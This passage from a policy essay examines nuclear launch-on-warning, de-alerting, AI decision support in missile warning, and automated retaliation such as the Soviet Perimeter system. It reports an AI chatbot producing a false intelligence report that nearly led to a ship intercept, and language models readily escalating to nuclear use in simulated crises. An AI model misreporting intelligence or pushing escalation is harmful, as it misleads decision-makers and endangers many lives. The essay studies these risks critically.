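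This works for the United States if the president keeps to the plan in a crisis, even if advisers point out that 400 missiles are unusable. It is less convincing for Russia, which depends more on land-based missiles and might ready them whatever the Americans did. But Russia would gain little by finishing the process first if American submarines could still retaliate.

Blair thought a few hundred survivable warheads would be enough to deter an attack, so a temporary lead in ready missiles would be worth very little. Keith Payne, a defence analyst quoted by Karas, doubted that so few could cover the necessary targets in Russia, China and hostile regional powers. A government that agrees with Payne has more reason to fear losing a race to put missiles back on alert.

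Podvig proposes a secret stand-down to prevent a race to re-alert, since neither side would see the other re-alerting. Ford thinks hidden measures would breed distrust. In his worst case, both countries secretly keep missiles ready while each believes the other has none, which tempts one of them to attack. That is unlikely under Podvig's plan, because each country would have to assume the other was fully ready. It could still happen if one side concluded from spies or satellites that the other's missiles were off alert.

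Karas thought delay might also calm a crisis. He compared the two countries to gunslingers who have left their guns with the barkeeper. They can still fetch the guns, but they have time to ask whether the quarrel is worth dying for. But he also thought a government might feel safer starting a conventional war, or seizing territory quickly, if a nuclear response would take days.

### Does anyone need to verify it?

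Karas proposed five tests for a stable de-alerting arrangement:

- Each side can readily see that the other has complied.
- The measures and the monitoring are affordable.
- Neither side's ability to survive an attack gets dangerously worse.
- Both sides need about the same time to re-alert.
- The arrangement helps arms reduction treaties rather than delaying them.

He added that any warheads removed from missiles must not become easier to steal. He found no measure that convincingly passed all the tests, though he accepted that people who saw less need for nuclear deterrence would apply them less strictly. The treaty test matters little now that New START has expired. Equal timing remains hard because the two countries rely on different weapons. Ford cited Russian experts who called combining equal timing with inspections "an almost insoluble task".

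De-alerting is also hard to verify. Suppose a country secretly keeps 20 of its 400 silo missiles ready to launch. Inspectors who check ten silos at random have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 40 raises the chance to 88 percent, provided that the inspectors can recognise a ready missile. According to Ford, better monitoring could also start a re-alerting race earlier, because each side would see sooner that the other had begun to re-alert.

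Podvig is right that a country doesn't need inspectors to protect itself from its own mistakes. But the United States also has to worry about Russian mistakes. Secretly disabling American missiles would neither stop a Russian launch nor make Russian officers less inclined to believe a false alarm. Reducing the risk of a Russian mistake would require Russia to know about the change, and the United States would want evidence that Russia had disabled its missiles too.

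### Is "hair trigger" a fair description?

Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said that hair-trigger alert is "not a thing" and that if missiles are on hair-trigger alert, so is a car parked in a driveway. Geller (2021), in *Our ICBMs Are Not on ‘Hair Trigger’ Alert*, reports this comparison and adds that a car is much easier to start than a missile is to launch. Missile crews have to decode a message, confirm its source, set the target and unlock the missile, among other steps. The president can also choose to wait.

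Richard was right that a missile is very unlikely to launch by itself. In January 1984 a faulty guidance computer made it appear that a Minuteman was starting its launch sequence, and security forces hurried to park a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later said there had been no real risk. But the crews' checks can't stop an inadvertent launch ordered in response to a false warning, because the order is genuine. Checking the warning is harder. Montoya and Kemp point out that satellites and radars can correctly detect a missile without revealing whether its warheads are armed. Russia has conducted test flights from Dombarovsky, where it also bases some of its silo missiles, so a launch detected there could be a test or an attack.

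Geller argues that a real attack would probably come during rising tension or a conventional war, so a false alarm is improbable. But a crisis also makes a false alarm more believable.

Planning can also push a president towards launching. General Lee Butler, who once led Strategic Command, said planners had to guarantee the destruction of 80 percent of the enemy's nuclear forces, and found they couldn't if the president waited for an attack to land. So they built a process that, in his words, "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch".

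### How sure would a president have to be?

Geller accepts that launching in response to a false alarm would be much worse than waiting out a real attack.

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, given everything the president knows. Let F be the loss from a mistaken launch. Let W be the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real, such as the loss of missiles that could have destroyed important targets. W leaves out the damage done by the incoming warheads, because a launch would not stop them. The expected losses are:

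launching: (1 − p) × F

waiting: p × W

Launching is the better choice only if p × W is greater than (1 − p) × F. Rearranged, the condition is:

p > F/(F + W)

The table sets F at 100 and uses invented values of W.

| What waiting would cost | W | Launch only if the attack is at least this likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| All ability to retaliate | 100 | 50% |
| Most of it | 25 | 80% |
| A small part of it | 5 | 95% |
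| Almost nothing | 1 | 99% |

A country with no survivable weapons might launch if it thought an attack was just over 50 percent likely to be real, but a country whose submarines can do nearly everything its ICBMs can should wait until it is almost certain the attack is real.

In the invented crisis used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule, an alarm from one sensor had a 91 percent chance of being real. That would justify a launch in the first two rows but not in the last two. If a second, independent sensor confirmed the alarm, the chance would rise to about 99.9 percent, enough to justify a launch in every row. So the threshold doesn't rule out launching on warning in principle.

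No president could know the probability that precisely. In the same example, leaders who overestimated the enemy's hostility thought an alarm was 91 percent likely to be real when the true figure was 9 percent. A hidden fault affecting both sensors could be just as misleading. When the threshold is 99 percent, even a small chance of such an error is a reason to wait.

### Does uncertainty deter at little cost?

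Defenders of launch on warning also value it for its effect before any warning arrives. Robert Scher, an assistant defence secretary under Obama, argued that the option creates uncertainty, which helps deter a large nuclear attack.

Montoya and Kemp reply that the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so the option of launching on warning makes a decision to launch more likely only when the alarm is false. This slightly understates the option's value, since launching early would also save missiles in a real attack. The strategist Herman Kahn, quoted by Ford, thought that plans for very quick reactions tended to be a façade because leaders feared an accidental war, and that "the buttons are not really connected". Such plans would not deter an enemy that suspected this.

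Keeping the option to launch on warning also adds risk, because a president might use it by mistake. Suppose that a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would be about equally disastrous, and that keeping the option adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. The option is then worth keeping only if it cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. If that chance would otherwise be 1 percent, the option has to prevent more than one attack in ten. If it would be only 0.05 percent, the option would add more risk than it removed even if it prevented every attack.

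These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate what defenders of launch on warning need to establish. The option matters only for an enemy that would accept retaliation from American submarines but not from submarines and ICBMs together. Few leaders seem likely to fit that description.

### Giving leaders more time instead

Ford proposes keeping the missiles on alert but reducing the pressure to launch them. He draws on Blair's argument that the command system is often more vulnerable than the weapons. Blair estimated that in the early 1970s, at least twice as many American weapons would have survived an attack as anyone could have controlled afterwards. Leaders who expect to lose contact with their submarines have a strong reason to launch at once, however many submarines survive.

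Ford therefore wants command posts and communications that would keep working after an attack. During the Cold War this looked hopeless because the Soviet Union could always aim more warheads at them, but he thought it had become more realistic as arsenals shrank. In terms of the threshold, better communications would reduce W, so a president would need more certainty before launching. Ford notes that the 2010 review similarly proposed investing in the command system to give the president as much time as possible.

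Ford also recommends missile defences, because a president who could shoot down a few missiles would feel less need to respond to a warning of a small attack. Such defences might have helped in a case like the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, but they would have been little use in the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, when screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. He accepts that a defence able to stop a large attack might create a new danger, because the first country to build one might be tempted to strike.

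Changing the president's instructions to the military would be cheaper. Andrew Brown, in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes replacing the requirement to respond promptly with plans to wait days or longer, and having the forces practise retaliating on that timetable. Karas considered a similar policy of never launching on warning, and thought it would also reduce the demand for weapons that can destroy enemy silos, which might make Russia less nervous.

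Because the missiles would stay on alert, neither change would start a re-alerting race or require inspectors. But a president would still be physically able to launch on warning, so both changes protect less well than a safety switch against a decision made in panic. A better command system would make the new instructions easier to follow, since leaders could wait without losing control of their forces.

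### China's growth and new American missiles

Recent defenders of keeping ICBMs ready to launch put more weight on China. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear policy for the US Air Force, told Congress in April 2026 that China is on course to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. RealClearWire's *Do Nuclear Numbers Matter?* (2026) cites an intelligence projection that China will have 700 ICBMs by 2035. Lyons argues in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* (2026) that the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time.

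A second large rival strengthens the case for having more survivable weapons, because the United States would still want enough left after a war with Russia to deter China. But it doesn't follow that the ICBMs have to stay on alert. Gebara says their readiness, number and wide dispersal create a "nearly insurmountable" targeting problem. Turning a safety switch in each silo would change only their readiness, so an enemy would still have to attack 400 silos.

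China's growth as a nuclear power could make re-alerting more dangerous, because Beijing might react to American preparations meant for Moscow. But it also makes staying on alert more dangerous. Wieninger and Malji (2026) warn in *Stability at the Nuclear Edge* that overlapping rivalries and faster decisions leave more room for miscalculation.

The United States plans to put its next ICBM, Sentinel, in new silos. Fetter (2026) reports in *Forced Into the Right Decision?* that Sentinel's estimated cost rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025, partly because of work on silos and other ground facilities. The new silos will be fixed targets like the old ones, so the argument for launching missiles before they are hit will continue for decades.

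The Heritage Foundation's *Forge Ahead With the Sentinel ICBM, but Consider Making It Mobile* suggests putting some of the missiles on trucks. They would stay in garrison in peacetime and spread out across the Great Plains in a crisis. Dispersed missiles would be much harder to destroy, so a president could wait. But dispersing them would be a visible preparation of the kind critics of de-alerting fear, and an enemy might want to strike before the missiles left garrison.

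The objection that waiting invites a first strike is strongest when applied to China. In a model described in CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, only two or three Chinese ICBMs would survive an American first strike, even if China filled all its new silos with armed missiles. China could save more by launching under attack, but it would need a better warning system. An American president could not be sure of destroying every missile, and two or three might be enough to deter an attack, but Chinese leaders may not want to depend on that. Taking American ICBMs off alert would not fully reassure them, because accurate American cruise missiles could do similar damage to the silos, according to CSIS.

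## Would AI decision support give leaders more time or less?

AI software could save a minute or two in processing warning data, and it might help officers clear false alarms much faster. It can't lengthen a missile's flight time or let a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Leaders would gain time only if their governments used the saved minutes for checking and deciding. But armed forces that use AI to choose targets seem to have used it mainly to act faster.

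### What the United States is building

Decision-support software sorts, combines or interprets information, or suggests options, but a human makes the decision. American warning systems already detect and track missiles semi-automatically, and operators interpret the results. Much of the newer work uses machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following a programmer's rules. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile.

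In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would combine radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one constantly updated account of missile and space threats. The unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software would attach a confidence score to each alert, then send the alert to an analyst or directly into "automated workflows".

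The call for proposals does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project as missile defence. But software that can quickly identify missiles for interceptor crews would also be useful to NORAD.

General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to human authority (quoted in Peters 2026, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*). Accelerating a decision could mean giving the president better information sooner or expecting the president to decide sooner.

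Nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be moving very quickly, and the public evidence is mostly about plans and prototypes. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that these uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continued on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, in remarks repeated by Futurism, that as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

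### Which steps could AI shorten?

Lieutenant Marsh's 1985 timetable for an ICBM attack is old, but it separates the steps that depend on computing from those that depend on physics or people. The last column below gives a rough judgement of how much time good software could save.

| Step | Marsh's estimate | What sets the pace | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch and computers work out its direction | 2 minutes | The missile must fly long enough to show its course | Part of the 2 minutes |
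| System labels the launch a threat | 30 seconds | Computing and operators' judgement | Up to 25 seconds |
| Radar confirms it | 3 to 7 minutes | The missile must rise above the horizon | Almost nothing |
| NORAD commander gives an assessment | 30 seconds | Human judgement | A few seconds |
| Officials reach and brief the president, who decides | 14 to 21 minutes | People | Perhaps a minute or more of briefing |
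| Crews receive the order and launch | 3 to 6 minutes | Security checks and crew procedures | Very little |

Even instant processing could save at most two and a half minutes in the first two steps, and software can't shorten the wait for the radar by much.

AI could do more good by helping officers recognise a false alarm. The table applies Barrett and his co-authors' formula for unresolved alarms, exp(−w/y), to the 30-day crisis used earlier. It starts from a 10-minute window (w) and their most likely time to clear an alarm, 3.5 minutes (y).

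| Change | Chance of at least one unresolved alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Leaders get one extra minute | 40% |
| Half as many alarms reach officers | 29% |
| Officers clear alarms twice as fast | 4% |
| Officers clear alarms twice as fast, but the window shrinks to 5 minutes | 49% |

Clearing alarms twice as fast helps far more than an extra minute does, but it doesn't help at all if the decision window also halves. The third row probably overstates the benefit of filtering software, because a filter would tend to remove the easy alarms that officers would have cleared anyway.

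Past incidents suggest which alarms software could help with. A program could have flagged the illogical numbers of June 1980 in seconds. Agahi suggests using AI this way, to look for unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. A program could also have quickly searched a catalogue of old rocket bodies for the object that a west coast radar reported in October 1979. Software would have helped much less in March 1980, when the Soviet missiles were real and officers had to watch them until it was clear where they would land.

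Agahi also describes a proposal to compare the heat signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This comparison might have exposed the Soviet satellite error of 1983, if the software had been trained to recognize sunlight in similar conditions.

People also have to believe a quick diagnosis for it to save time. In June 1980, the duty officers doubted the warning early on, but their conference still did not end quickly.

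The largest gain in time, perhaps hours, could come before any launch. Software that sifts satellite images and intercepted signals should be well suited to the daily watch on Russian forces that Chambers and colleagues wanted to revive. But the information would often be ambiguous. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a hypothetical exercise that begins with AI detecting mobile missile launchers on the move. A worried official then takes the movement for possible preparations, and the crisis worsens even though the software has made no mistake.

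### Would better options help a president?

Christopher Ford, who argued in 2010 for reducing the pressure on leaders while keeping missiles on alert, defends AI decision support on similar grounds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) says it should be compared with what a president has now, a short menu of prepared attacks and a few minutes to choose one. With AI, a president might ask to spare some targets or add others, and see an estimate of the civilian deaths. The result might be worse than what experienced advisers could produce in several days, but a president facing a warning of attack won't have that long.

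Ford is right about the comparison, but the help he describes is in choosing how to retaliate. It doesn't help leaders establish whether the attack is real, and if the alarm is false, any retaliation would be a disaster.

More options can also change what people are willing to choose. Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent among those told it would kill 2 million. The researchers call this weak response to a twentyfold difference in deaths "psychic numbing."

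Later the participants considered both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but 40 percent now supported one of the two strikes. Killing 100,000 people apparently seemed more acceptable when compared with killing 2 million.

The participants were members of the public imagining a war, with no missiles on the way and no deadline. They also each answered twice, which may have affected their second answers. The results therefore can't be used to predict what a president would do, but they cast doubt on the idea that having more options simply leads to a more careful decision.

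Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, wants AI to forecast how an enemy would respond. He imagines a model estimating that destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional American weapons would carry a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases and a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam. Commanders would treat such estimates as one input among several. He argues that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they can predict an enemy better than people can.

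Nobody can check that condition yet, because no country has ever responded to such an attack and there are no results to compare the forecasts with. Ford is more sceptical than Peters. He suspects that machines acting on their own would handle deterrence and escalation badly, since both depend on leaders' fears, hopes and moral judgements.

### Too few attacks to learn from

Developers of missile-tracking software can learn from many real launches, including tests and space missions, but they have no recordings of a nuclear attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, forces move in unusual ways and an enemy may be trying to deceive the sensors. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that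 an opponent can craft false data that a neural network will misidentify with high confidence, or tamper with the network's training data.

Simulated attacks can fill part of the gap, and the Defense Innovation Unit says it will favour companies that can produce or use them. If a program recognised all of 300 simulated attacks, its developers could be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than 1 percent of attacks like those. They would know much less about how it would handle a real attack, which might differ from anything they had simulated. Simulations also have to be kept off live warning displays, where one caused a false alarm at NORAD in November 1979.

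The choice of examples also affects what a confidence score means. Suppose developers train a program on equal numbers of attacks and false alarms, and it gives a new alarm a score of 99 percent. That score is correct only if half of all alarms are real. In the calm period used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule, about one alarm in a thousand was real, so the chance that this one is real is:

(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%

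An officer who saw "99 percent" on the screen could overestimate the chance of an attack by a factor of eleven. Developers can correct the score for calm periods, but to correct it in a crisis they would need to know how likely an attack had become, and leaders are unsure of that.

### Two programs, one sensor

AI could weaken the rule that satellites and radars must both confirm an attack, without anyone intending it. If two programs analyse the same satellite data, their agreement may look like confirmation even when both are repeating the same sensor error.

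In the earlier hypothetical crisis, an independent second sensor reduced 99 false alarms to about one. If the second check were instead a program that read the first sensor's data and repeated half of its errors, about 50 false alarms would remain.

Fusion software may interpret a faint radar echo in light of what the satellites have reported. That can be a sensible way to find real missiles, but the radar result is then no longer an independent check on the satellites. An officer who sees one combined score also can't tell how much each sensor contributed. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers found the mistake by comparing their screens with readings from the sensors themselves.

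The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for some protection against this by requiring the software to show its reasoning and record where each piece of data came from. But an officer may not have time to read that record, particularly if the software was bought because there was too much data to read.

### How carefully do people check the machine?

A case from spring 2026 shows how an AI error can look authoritative. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported that during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler's (2026) account of their story, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the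 ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board before officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. The report's familiar format seems to have hidden how weak the evidence was. Officials had time to go back and check it, but a president with ten minutes might not.

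Agahi makes a similar point about warning, citing *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat. Its assessment could still influence decisions without showing what it leaves out.

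Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment on it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers examined how the advice affected participants' answers and how this effect varied with their knowledge of AI.

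People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected how much they trusted it.

Most of the participants were not military officers, and misidentifying an aircraft had no serious consequences. A warning officer has years of practice and may be far more careful. Even so, the result casts doubt on short training courses as a solution, since they might produce people who know just enough to trust the software too much. Podvig's warning about trusted systems also applies here.

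Too much information can have the same effect as too little time. Slovic and Lin argue that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them, even when all are accurate. An officer who can't read everything has to rely on a summary, which is hardest to check when the most is happening.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In the best-known recent experiment, early in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play opposing national leaders in nuclear crises. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* identifies the models as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each received intelligence assessments and a set of options for escalating. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the 21 games.

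The rules contributed to some of the escalation. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent did not know this was an accident. A forum post titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents could only make matters worse and that they began only after a game had reached the nuclear threshold. By the post's count, accidents led to full-scale nuclear war twice as often as the models' own choices did.

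The criticism is sound but limited. The accidents started only at the threshold, so they can't explain how the models got there. The study is therefore better evidence of how readily the models approached nuclear use than of how far they would have gone afterwards.

The 95 percent figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. The models faced no consequences, and their choices may depend heavily on the instructions and the list of options. No people played the same game, so the figure can't show that AI is more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons. Results for these three models also may not hold for later ones.

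The simulations also don't closely resemble early warning. They can reveal worrying tendencies in a model that advises a leader, such as treating nuclear use as one more step in a contest. They don't test whether software can distinguish a missile from a patch of sunlight, or whether an adviser's suggestion would change a president's mind.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports similar simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. The model receives military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and must weigh escalation against restraint. Hundreds of runs produce a range of outcomes. The paper describes the goal as exploration, not prediction, which is much more modest than the use Peters proposes. A surprising outcome can help a planner notice a danger in advance, but it would be reckless to treat the share of runs that ended in nuclear war as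 a probability while missiles were in the air.

### Where the saved minutes go

The Cold War precedent is discouraging. When infrared satellites gave American planners extra warning time, they used it to prepare a launch before impact rather than reserving all of it for checking whether an attack was real.

AI-assisted targeting in conventional war provides more recent evidence. Ford cites a report that Project Maven, a Pentagon system for identifying targets, lets one operator approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At that rate, the operator spends an average of 45 seconds on each target, down from two minutes. An army could instead use the same software to examine 30 targets more thoroughly.

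Ford mentions an account of operators accepting Maven's suggestions in rapid succession. Reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that helped list 37,000 people as possible targets in Gaza, describe officers under pressure acting as a "rubber stamp". Ford says he can't judge from outside whether these criticisms are fair, and that the operators may just be much better at their work than before.

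The 2026 war with Iran fits the same pattern. Scharre and Depp write that AI supported American intelligence analysis and planning. According to Agahi, the military also used it to identify potential targets, which greatly reduced the time needed for targeting. Commanders want even faster targeting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool and concerns about how to govern it.

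On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Neither the death toll nor the military's general use of AI in the war shows that AI contributed to the strike. To show that, an investigation would have to find that software selected the school, passed on an error about it or led someone to skip a check. The strike is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it does show how deadly a mistaken target can be.

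A commander who saves a minute on targeting can always use it to strike something else, but a president facing a single attack has only one decision to make, and the missiles' flight time sets the deadline. A minute saved in processing the warning would therefore normally go to the president, unless planners moved the deadline or gave someone else more to do.

The bigger risk is that AI gives the other side less time to decide. Horowitz and colleagues note that machine learning could help an attacker find and follow mobile missiles and submarines, although the attacker would need that information in real time. They also think that countries that fear losing the ability to retaliate are the most likely to accept risky automation. If American software made Russia's truck-mounted missiles easier to find, Russian leaders would have more reason to launch early and to rely on software themselves.

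Faster conventional war could also cause false alarms, which worries Ford more than AI in nuclear command itself. Software that picks the most useful conventional targets might recommend striking a command centre or radar that also serves nuclear forces. The country that was hit could mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker's commanders may not notice this danger if they are approving dozens of targets an hour.

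In The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, Daniel Boguslaw argues from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that the Pentagon is bringing AI into "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles while they are still on the ground, by means such as sabotage, cyberattacks and air strikes. Most Cold War false alarms were mistaken reports that missiles were already flying. Software that predicts a launch could produce a false alarm before anything has left the ground, and neither checking radar nor waiting half an hour would disprove it.

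### Reviewing nuclear systems for AI risks

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls on every nuclear-armed state to examine these risks through fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic checks of how well a country protects its nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent and unauthorised use. She argues that a promise of human control is not enough, because AI may shorten decision time so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. Earlier reviewers could also assume that equipment behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately. Neither assumption is safe for AI that changes quickly and comes mostly from commercial companies whose staff know little about nuclear operations.

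A review like this could measure some of what is now guesswork. Reviewers could replay the alarms of 1979 and 1980 to officers with and without the software, and time how long each group takes to find the fault. They could also feed the software a convincing error and count how many officers catch it. The results would give an estimate of y, the average time to clear an alarm. The window, w, depends on the war plans, so reviewers would also have to find out whether planners had already counted on the time the software is supposed to save.

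## Would automating retaliation solve the time problem?

If leaders can't make a sound decision in the few minutes before warheads land, they could decide in advance and leave a machine, or officers in a bunker, to carry out the decision. This makes a false alarm less dangerous if only nuclear explosions can trigger the response, because leaders can then leave a doubtful warning unanswered, knowing that retaliation will follow even if they die. But if sensor reports alone can trigger it, nobody has a chance to notice that the reports are wrong.

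### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, for sending launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership. Accounts by Podvig and by Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, suggest roughly this sequence:

1. During a crisis, the leaders sent the preliminary command, which gave a reserve command post conditional authority to order a launch.
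2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The reserve post checked whether the leadership and the General Staff's central command post had survived. If they had, the decision stayed with them.
4. If there had been explosions and the leadership was gone, the post could launch command missiles, which were rockets that carried radio equipment.
5. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the command missiles broadcast the launch order directly to the nuclear missiles below, bypassing their crews.

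The Soviet military tested the last two steps on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, a radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The command missile took off and relayed the order to an ICBM in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

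Experts disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch at step four. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and wrote that a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said in a 1992 interview that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the system and that nobody needed to push a button (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). When asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was switched off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

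Podvig thinks the fully automatic version never operated. His best evidence is a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department in charge of the arms industry. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006) quotes Belyakov's complaint that officials had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". Belyakov wrote this after the 1984 test, and he would hardly have complained that officials had neglected a system the country already had.

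Podvig's version is more convincing than Korobushin's, though Podvig acknowledges that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. Korobushin's account deserves some weight because he knew the control systems well. But he was telling an American that President Carter's plans for nuclear war "would have been futile", so he had a reason to make retaliation sound certain.

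### What waiting for explosions achieves

None of the false alarms described so far involved a nuclear explosion, so none could have triggered a launch by Perimeter if its sensors were working. A mistaken launch would require that leaders had activated the system, sensors had reported explosions and the post had wrongly concluded that the leadership was gone. Barrett's 2016 paper for RAND still treats the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

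One accident could satisfy both of the last two conditions. If a single nuclear weapon exploded by mistake in Moscow during a crisis, the sensors would correctly detect it and the leaders might well be dead. Had they survived, the leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident and not retaliated. With them dead, only the officers in the reserve post could make that decision, which is a good reason to have people there.

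Perimeter also removed only one reason to launch early. Leaders no longer had to fear dying before they could give the order, but they could still lose most of their silo missiles by waiting. Korobushin said the main aim of the control system he worked on was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. In his timetable, radar confirmed the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed a minute to get ready. He thought this left enough time to launch even if the leaders took more than 10 minutes to decide. If he was right, Soviet leaders could still launch on warning, and Perimeter was a backup.

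The United States dealt with the same fear mostly by delegating authority to people. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The country also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but according to TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, a person had to decide to use them. Commanders can notice when the evidence is inconsistent, which a simple trigger can't do. But giving more people launch authority increases the risk that someone might misuse it, and Blair wanted the president to revoke these arrangements.

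### The proposal for an American system

The best-known proposal to automate American retaliation is Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, a 2019 essay by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to the US Air Force. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

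Lowther and McGiffin considered three solutions. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting ICBMs on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could deploy weapons close to its rivals, so that they would also be short of time and might agree to arms control. They saw serious drawbacks in all three and suggested a fourth. The president would approve responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the launch.

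They recognised that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the machine would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat". Under their proposal, a false alarm could start a war without anybody believing the alarm.

The essay is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI has failed in many ways and that it can't learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go. They also wrote that building such a system was not their main concern. Seven weeks later, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) acknowledged that most of the response had been critical and explained that the essay's title was meant to attract readers to a neglected subject.

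O'Brien (2019), one of those critics, argued in *Whither Skynet?* that the new Russian weapons changed little. He pointed out that a hypersonic glider takes longer than an ordinary ICBM to travel a long distance, that Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can hit only targets near the coast, and that submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He was right that these threats are less new than they seem, but gliders can still shorten decision time if radars detect them later than ICBMs.

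O'Brien's argument about data is stronger. In Go, both players can see every stone. Before a nuclear war, an enemy would try to feed false information to American sensors, and earlier fighting might have damaged satellites and communications. A machine that treated lost data as a sign of attack would be dangerous, but O'Brien doubted that one designed to ignore such losses would respond any better than the people it replaced.

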